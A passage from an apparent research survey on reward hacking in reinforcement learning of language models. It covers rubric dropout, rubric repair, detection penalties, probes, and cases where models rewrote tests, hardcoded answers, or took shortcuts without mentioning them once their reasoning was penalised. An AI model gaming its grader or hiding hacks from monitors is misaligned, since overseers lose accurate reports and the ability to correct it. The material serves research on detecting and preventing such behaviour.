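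On average, dropout changes only the scale of one response's lead over another, and GRPO's standardisation largely removes that change. Dropout also adds noise, which is greatest when a lead depends on a single criterion. Suppose f is one half and a response leads another by 10 points before normalisation. If the whole lead comes from one criterion, it is 10 points half the time and zero otherwise, so its average is 5 and its standard deviation is also 5. If it comes from ten one-point criteria, the average is still 5 but the standard deviation is only 1.6. Yang and colleagues suggest, only as intuition, that this slows the learning of tricks that satisfy one criterion. The same reasoning implies that dropout does little against padding that satisfies many criteria at once.

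Dropout failed to prevent hacking in Li and colleagues' three-channel experiment, but RubricHub's rubrics still have many criteria after half are dropped. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge. They tested the policies every 20 steps on the HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA benchmarks. The table shows the gold judge's percentage scores, both at their peak and averaged over steps 400 to 600.

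| Task and model size | Peak, no dropout | Peak, half dropped | Later average, no dropout | Later average, 30% dropped | Later average, half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Medicine, 4 billion | 27.9 | 28.8 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 8 billion | 31.2 | 31.5 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Science, 1.7 billion | 50.3 | 52.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |
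| Science, 4 billion | 63.2 | 63.4 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 8 billion | 67.5 | 69.8 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout raised the later average by up to 3.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science, but it hardly changed the peaks. In science, all three runs with the largest model peaked near step 200. By step 600 the gold score had fallen 21.5 points without dropout, 18.0 with 30% of criteria dropped and 16.4 with half dropped. Developers who could have stopped at the peak would therefore have gained much less from dropout.

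The medical gains are also uncertain. The 3.0-point gain came from a single run of the 4-billion-parameter model, and a second run with half the criteria dropped averaged 23.1, no better than training without dropout. The science gains are more convincing because they appear at every model size. Yang and colleagues also tried other settings in medicine with the largest model. Dropping 60% of the criteria gave a later average of 27.7, and weighting criteria more heavily when responses differed on them gave 27.0, both slightly below the 28.2 without dropout.

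*Block dropout* groups criteria with similar wording before training and drops each group as a unit. If three criteria state the same requirement and each is dropped independently with a 50% chance, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. The rest of the time, at least one copy keeps rewarding the same behaviour. Dropping them as a group removes the requirement about half the time.

When half the criteria were dropped, the later average was higher with block dropout than with ordinary dropout, by 1.5 to 2.2 points in science and 0.8 to 2.8 points in medicine. The 2.8-point gain comes from the second runs of the 4-billion-parameter model. In the first runs, block dropout was 1.1 points behind.

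### Repairing the rubric before training

Dropout leaves the wording of the rubric unchanged, so it can't supply a missing criterion. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches for omissions before training starts. In one of its examples, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the response gets full marks.

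Their method, RubricArmor, repeats an attack and a repair:

1. A language model writes a response that should satisfy every criterion but fail the task, and describes the defect.
2. A verifier checks that the response gets full marks. A quality judge, which does not see the rubric, checks that the defect is real and serious.
3. A repair model revises the rubric. The method keeps the revision only if the bad response now loses marks and a reviewer confirms that the other valid criteria remain intact.

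The process runs for up to seven rounds but stops early if three consecutive rounds produce no accepted revision. The same language model fills every role except the verifier, so a defect it can't detect is likely to remain.

The researchers measured how often the rubrics gave the better of two responses a higher score. Across nine test sets, this accuracy averaged 77.1% with RubricArmor, 74.0% with the best competing method and 70.1% with rubrics written in one attempt. When the attacker described possible defects without writing a response, accuracy was only 71.7%. The number of criteria hardly changed, so the improvement came from better criteria.

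They then used the rubrics to train three policies with GRPO. RubricArmor did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 15.6% before training to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the best competing method. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the competing method had a slightly higher ordinary win rate but a lower length-controlled one. This suggests that RubricArmor's gains don't come from longer answers. The comparisons are only indirect evidence about reward hacking, because they don't show whether quality eventually fell as the rubric reward rose.

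### Checking that the credited content is there

Even a complete rubric fails if the judge accepts empty claims. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes responses that earn credit by asserting that they are correct or satisfy the rubric. When a language model regraded 3,082 responses flagged for this, with instructions not to reward such claims alone, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) likewise tells its judge not to reward length, headings or confident wording in themselves, and uses tools to check simple requirements such as the number of bullet points.

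In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) use the term *vacuous credit* for credit given for content that is missing from a response. In one of their examples, the rubric requires the model to ask where a patient lives. The response says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gives it credit.

To measure the problem, they took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements and kept the required content, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. Deleting the required content instead of generic statements thus lowered the rate by only 11.1 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 25.2 for GPT-5.4-mini.

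MetaRubric asks the judge for three scores between 0 and 1. *Satisfaction* measures whether the response fulfils the criterion, *coverage* whether it contains the required information or action, and *support* whether the evidence backs it up. The credit is

min(satisfaction, coverage, support).

A response with scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 therefore earns only 0.1. The method also lowers the total reward if the response contains padding or makes unsupported claims elsewhere. On most tasks, a small language model then answers multiple-choice questions using only the response, and this step adds a reward for stating the relevant facts.

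Between stages of training, MetaRubric gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy fails most often and rewrites ambiguous criteria. It accepts a new wording only if the judge's scores then agree better with those of a reference panel and a review confirms that the requirement has not changed.

Fan and Yoon trained three small models on medical tasks. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions with known answers, MetaRubric was 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points more accurate than GRPO with a fixed judge. Much of this gain was possible without changing the rubric. Dr. GRPO, the variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, came within 0.4 to 1.8 points of MetaRubric on all three models. Each result comes from a single run, so the differences between Dr. GRPO and MetaRubric may be due to chance.

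On HealthBench-Hard, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 13.0% accuracy with MetaRubric, 10.6% with ordinary GRPO and 13.3% with Dr. GRPO. Removing the coverage and support checks lowered MetaRubric's score by 1.2 points, while freezing the rubric's wording and weights lowered it by 3.2. Retraining the original model with the finished rubric gave only 9.0%, so the benefit seems to depend on revising the rubric as the policy's errors change.

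## Penalties for detected reward hacking

MetaRubric lowers the reward for padding and unsupported claims. Developers can use the same approach against any exploit they know how to recognise. A *detection penalty* adds a second objective, avoiding exploits, to the task reward:

training reward = r(x, y) − p · D(x, y).

Here r is the task reward, D is 1 if a detector flags the response as an exploit and 0 otherwise, and p is the size of the penalty. The detector can be a program that checks for altered files, a language model that reads the response, or a *probe* (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations). In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) propose a similar repair for models that have finished training. They estimate which part of the reward comes from hacking, then remove it, subtract it or limit it with a Lagrange multiplier.

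*Screening* uses the same detector but discards flagged responses, so the policy learns nothing from them, whereas a large enough penalty makes them less likely. Suppose GRPO samples eight responses to a problem. Four are wrong and get a reward of 0, and four are exploits that would get 1, but the detector flags them all. With screening, the four remaining rewards are equal, so the policy learns nothing from the group. With a penalty of 2, the exploits get a reward of −1 and an advantage of −1. With a penalty of 1, they get the same reward as the wrong answers, so the policy again learns nothing from the group.

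### When exploiting still pays

Suppose an undetected exploit earns R and an honest attempt earns V on average. The detector flags a share h of exploits and, by mistake, a share f of honest attempts. Exploiting still pays if R − h·p > V − f·p. For a detector that flags exploits more often than honest attempts, this means

p < (R − V) / (h − f).

*Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of defences against reward hacking in coding, includes a run in which the penalty was too small. A correct program earned 3 points and correct formatting another 0.5, so an undetected exploit earned 3.5 points and a correctly formatted wrong answer earned 0.5. The penalty for a detected exploit was 3 points, which reduced its reward to 0.5. The detector caught 90% of exploits, so an exploit earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points on average. This was more than a wrong answer earned, and the policy learned to hack.

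The table repeats the calculation for other detectors, assuming no false alarms.

| Share of exploits caught | Average reward for an exploit, p = 3 | Penalty at which an exploit earns no more than a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 6.0 |

With the 90% detector, exploiting has a higher expected reward than honest work only on problems where an honest attempt succeeds less than 10% of the time. On those problems, GRPO can reinforce exploits even when the detector catches nearly all of them. Suppose a group of 16 responses contains six wrong answers and ten exploits, and the detector flags nine of the exploits. The missed exploit receives a reward of 3.5 and the other fifteen responses receive 0.5. The missed exploit then has an advantage of +3.87, and each of the others has −0.26. The advantages of the ten exploits add up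 to +1.55, so training still reinforces exploiting overall.

The researchers calculate that a penalty of 4 would have lowered the average reward for an exploit to −0.1. A larger penalty also takes more points from honest attempts that are flagged by mistake. If the detector also flagged 10% of honest attempts, the penalty would have to exceed 3.75, and each of those attempts would lose more than that.

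### Countdown-Code

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task on which hacking can be measured exactly. The model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. It receives one file containing the problem and another containing the test, and it can edit both. It can fill in the expression honestly, or it can hack by changing the numbers or the target, or by rewriting the test so that it always passes. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, and the true reward is 1 only if the expression solves the original problem.

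The researchers first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, but about 1.2% of these were hacks. After reinforcement learning on the proxy reward, the model hacked on over 96% of problems.

A penalty p reduced the reward for a response that passed the test without solving the problem from 1 to 1 − p. Penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all brought hacking below 20%, and larger penalties reduced it more. With p = 0.25, a hack still earns 0.75, which is more than an honest attempt earns on average on any problem the policy solves less than 75% of the time.

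True reward kept improving throughout training with the penalties. Instructions not to change the tests also suppressed hacking, but true reward fell to zero with the stricter wording and was only about 0.4 with the milder one. Removing the hacks from the fine-tuning data before reinforcement learning began worked best. Hacking stayed near zero and true reward reached about 0.78.

The penalty also reduced hacking on programming problems outside the training task. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that hacked fell from 0.38 without a penalty to 0.15 with one on HumanEval, and from 0.14 to 0.03 on a set of LeetCode problems. On these problems, the model mostly hardcoded expected answers instead of rewriting the test as it had on the training task. GPT-5-nano identified the hacks, and its labels agreed moderately to substantially with human labels. The original model's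 rate on HumanEval was 0.03, so the penalty removed much, but not all, of the increase in hacking caused by training.

The experiment used the true reward to decide which responses to penalise. With p = 1, the penalised reward would equal the true reward. Khalifa and colleagues argue that a detection penalty needs less information, because hacking in their task requires editing a file, which an automatic file comparison would reveal. That works when the model has no legitimate reason to edit those files, but ordinary software work can include changing tests. Filtering the fine-tuning data requires the true reward only once, before training.

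### Perfect and imperfect detectors

*Steering RL Training* tested how good a detector has to be. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO on LeetCode problems. The prompt named the function that would test the solution, and a loophole let the model replace that function with its own. A response counted as a hack if it passed only the model's own tests. Before training, the model hacked or tried to in 0.09% of responses. Without a defence, the model discovered the loophole within about 100 steps in every run, and the trained models hacked 79% of the time.

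The researchers combined penalties and screening with four kinds of detector, running each combination three times:

- A perfect detector, which ran the full set of correct tests.
- The same detector with some of its labels flipped, to give an accuracy of 90% or 70%.
- A probe trained on the activations of the original model as it read hacked and honest solutions.
- A language model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5.

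With the perfect detector, the hacking rate was about 0% with penalties and 0.9% with screening. Both sets of models also solved more problems than models trained without the loophole, which the researchers could not fully explain. Under screening, hacking gradually increased even though no hack contributed to an update. Some correct solutions also replaced the test function, and training continued to reinforce those.

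Overall accuracy was a poor guide to how well an imperfect detector prevented hacking. Penalties based on the 90% detector left an average of 15% hacking, because one of the three runs learned the exploit. The probe was only about 80% accurate during training, but penalties based on it reduced hacking to 0%. The researchers suggest the probe may detect early signs of hacking. The language model judge was right only about half the time, but it caught 85% to 95% of hacks, and penalties based on it still gave protection. Screening with the same judge failed in two of three runs.

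False alarms mainly affected how well the models learned to program. Models trained with less accurate detectors solved fewer problems. At equal detector accuracy, models trained with screening performed about 2.3 percentage points better than those trained with penalties, since discarding a legitimate answer does less damage than penalizing it. But screening prevented hacking less reliably. Across all detectors, hacking exceeded 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. The ranking of the detectors is uncertain because there were only three runs per combination, and most ended with either almost no hacking or a great deal.

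The perfect detector shows what a penalty could achieve, but developers with such a detector would have little need for a penalty, because they could use the full set of correct tests as the reward. The probe needed less information during training, but its examples of hacking came from models that had already learned to exploit loopholes, and someone had to know which of those models' solutions were hacks.

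### Penalties in the reward and in the loss

In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) trained their detectors before the policy had learned to hack. They used another language model to write hacked and honest solutions to coding problems. They then had the original policy, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, read these solutions, and trained the detectors on its internal activations. Their main detector, RET, compresses the sequence of activations into a few numbers, one of which is used as a hacking score.

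They then compared putting the penalty in the reward with putting it in the loss. The reward penalty works like the ones above but applies to individual tokens. Each flagged token lost 4 points, and a response with many strongly flagged tokens also lost the 4 points for passing the tests. The loss penalty adds the detector's score directly to the quantity that training minimises. Training can then lower the score by adjusting the policy's activations, whether or not the policy's answers change.

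The table shows in how many of three runs hacking stayed low for 720 steps, twice the length of the original training.

| Detector | Penalty in the reward | Penalty in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| RET | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| RET with a different output layer | Not tested | 2 of 3 |
| Linear probe | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Difference between average activations | Stopped at step 90 | 0 of 3 |

The RET loss penalties kept hacking low for roughly the first 300 steps, so a shorter experiment would have made them look successful. The reward-penalty run that stopped early used a detector that also flagged ordinary text, and the policy's reward fell to zero. With the two successful reward penalties, the policy also solved a larger share of held-out problems without hacking than either the original model or the policy trained without a penalty. RET had no clear advantage over the simpler linear probe.

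To test whether the detectors still worked, the researchers then had the trained policies read 553 labelled responses, about half of them hacks. After training with reward penalties, the detectors still flagged nearly all the hacks. After training with loss penalties, they flagged none of the responses at their original thresholds, even in the two runs where hacking had stayed low. In the runs that used RET's standard output layer, its scores still separated hacking tokens from honest ones almost perfectly. Resetting the threshold might therefore help, but Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not test this.

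These detectors did not need the true reward for each response during training, but the researchers had to know what kind of hacking to expect. The environment had three known exploits, and the examples for the detectors showed these exploits. The researchers also adjusted one of RET's thresholds after looking at responses from a model that had learned to hack.

### The detector as another proxy

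The main objection to detection penalties is that the detector is another proxy, with its own estimation and specification errors. A policy trained on r − p · D can still gain from any exploit the detector misses.

Training may make detectors less reliable. In the runs of *Steering RL Training* where the model learned to hack despite a probe or language model judge, the detector's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points during training. In the other runs it changed little. The model learned to hack in too few runs to show that the fall in accuracy caused the hacking.

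A detector can also work against the exploits it covers while others remain. Ustaomeroglu and Qu used RET to adjust the activations of a policy that already hacked, steering it during generation. Exploits of the test system fell from 24 in 64 responses to none, but a language model reviewer still found some answers with hardcoded test outputs.

A penalty can make hacking harder to notice. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

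Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes the run as small and not part of any production model. Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common during training, so the fall in open discussion of hacking did not reflect a fall in hacking itself. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer be based on the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests the penalty caused the fall in discussion, but the quoted figures don't show whether it also affected how often the model hacked.

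Such a penalty can deprive developers of one of their best sources of evidence. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that GPT-4o detected reward hacking much better when it could read a coding agent's reasoning than when it saw only the agent's actions and outputs. Google gives its accidental run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu also applied their reward penalties to the reasoning, yet hacking stayed near zero according to rules that checked only the final answer. Their detectors used internal activations instead of words, and a heavily flagged response also lost its reward for passing the tests. Either difference might explain the better result, but no experiment has separated their effects.
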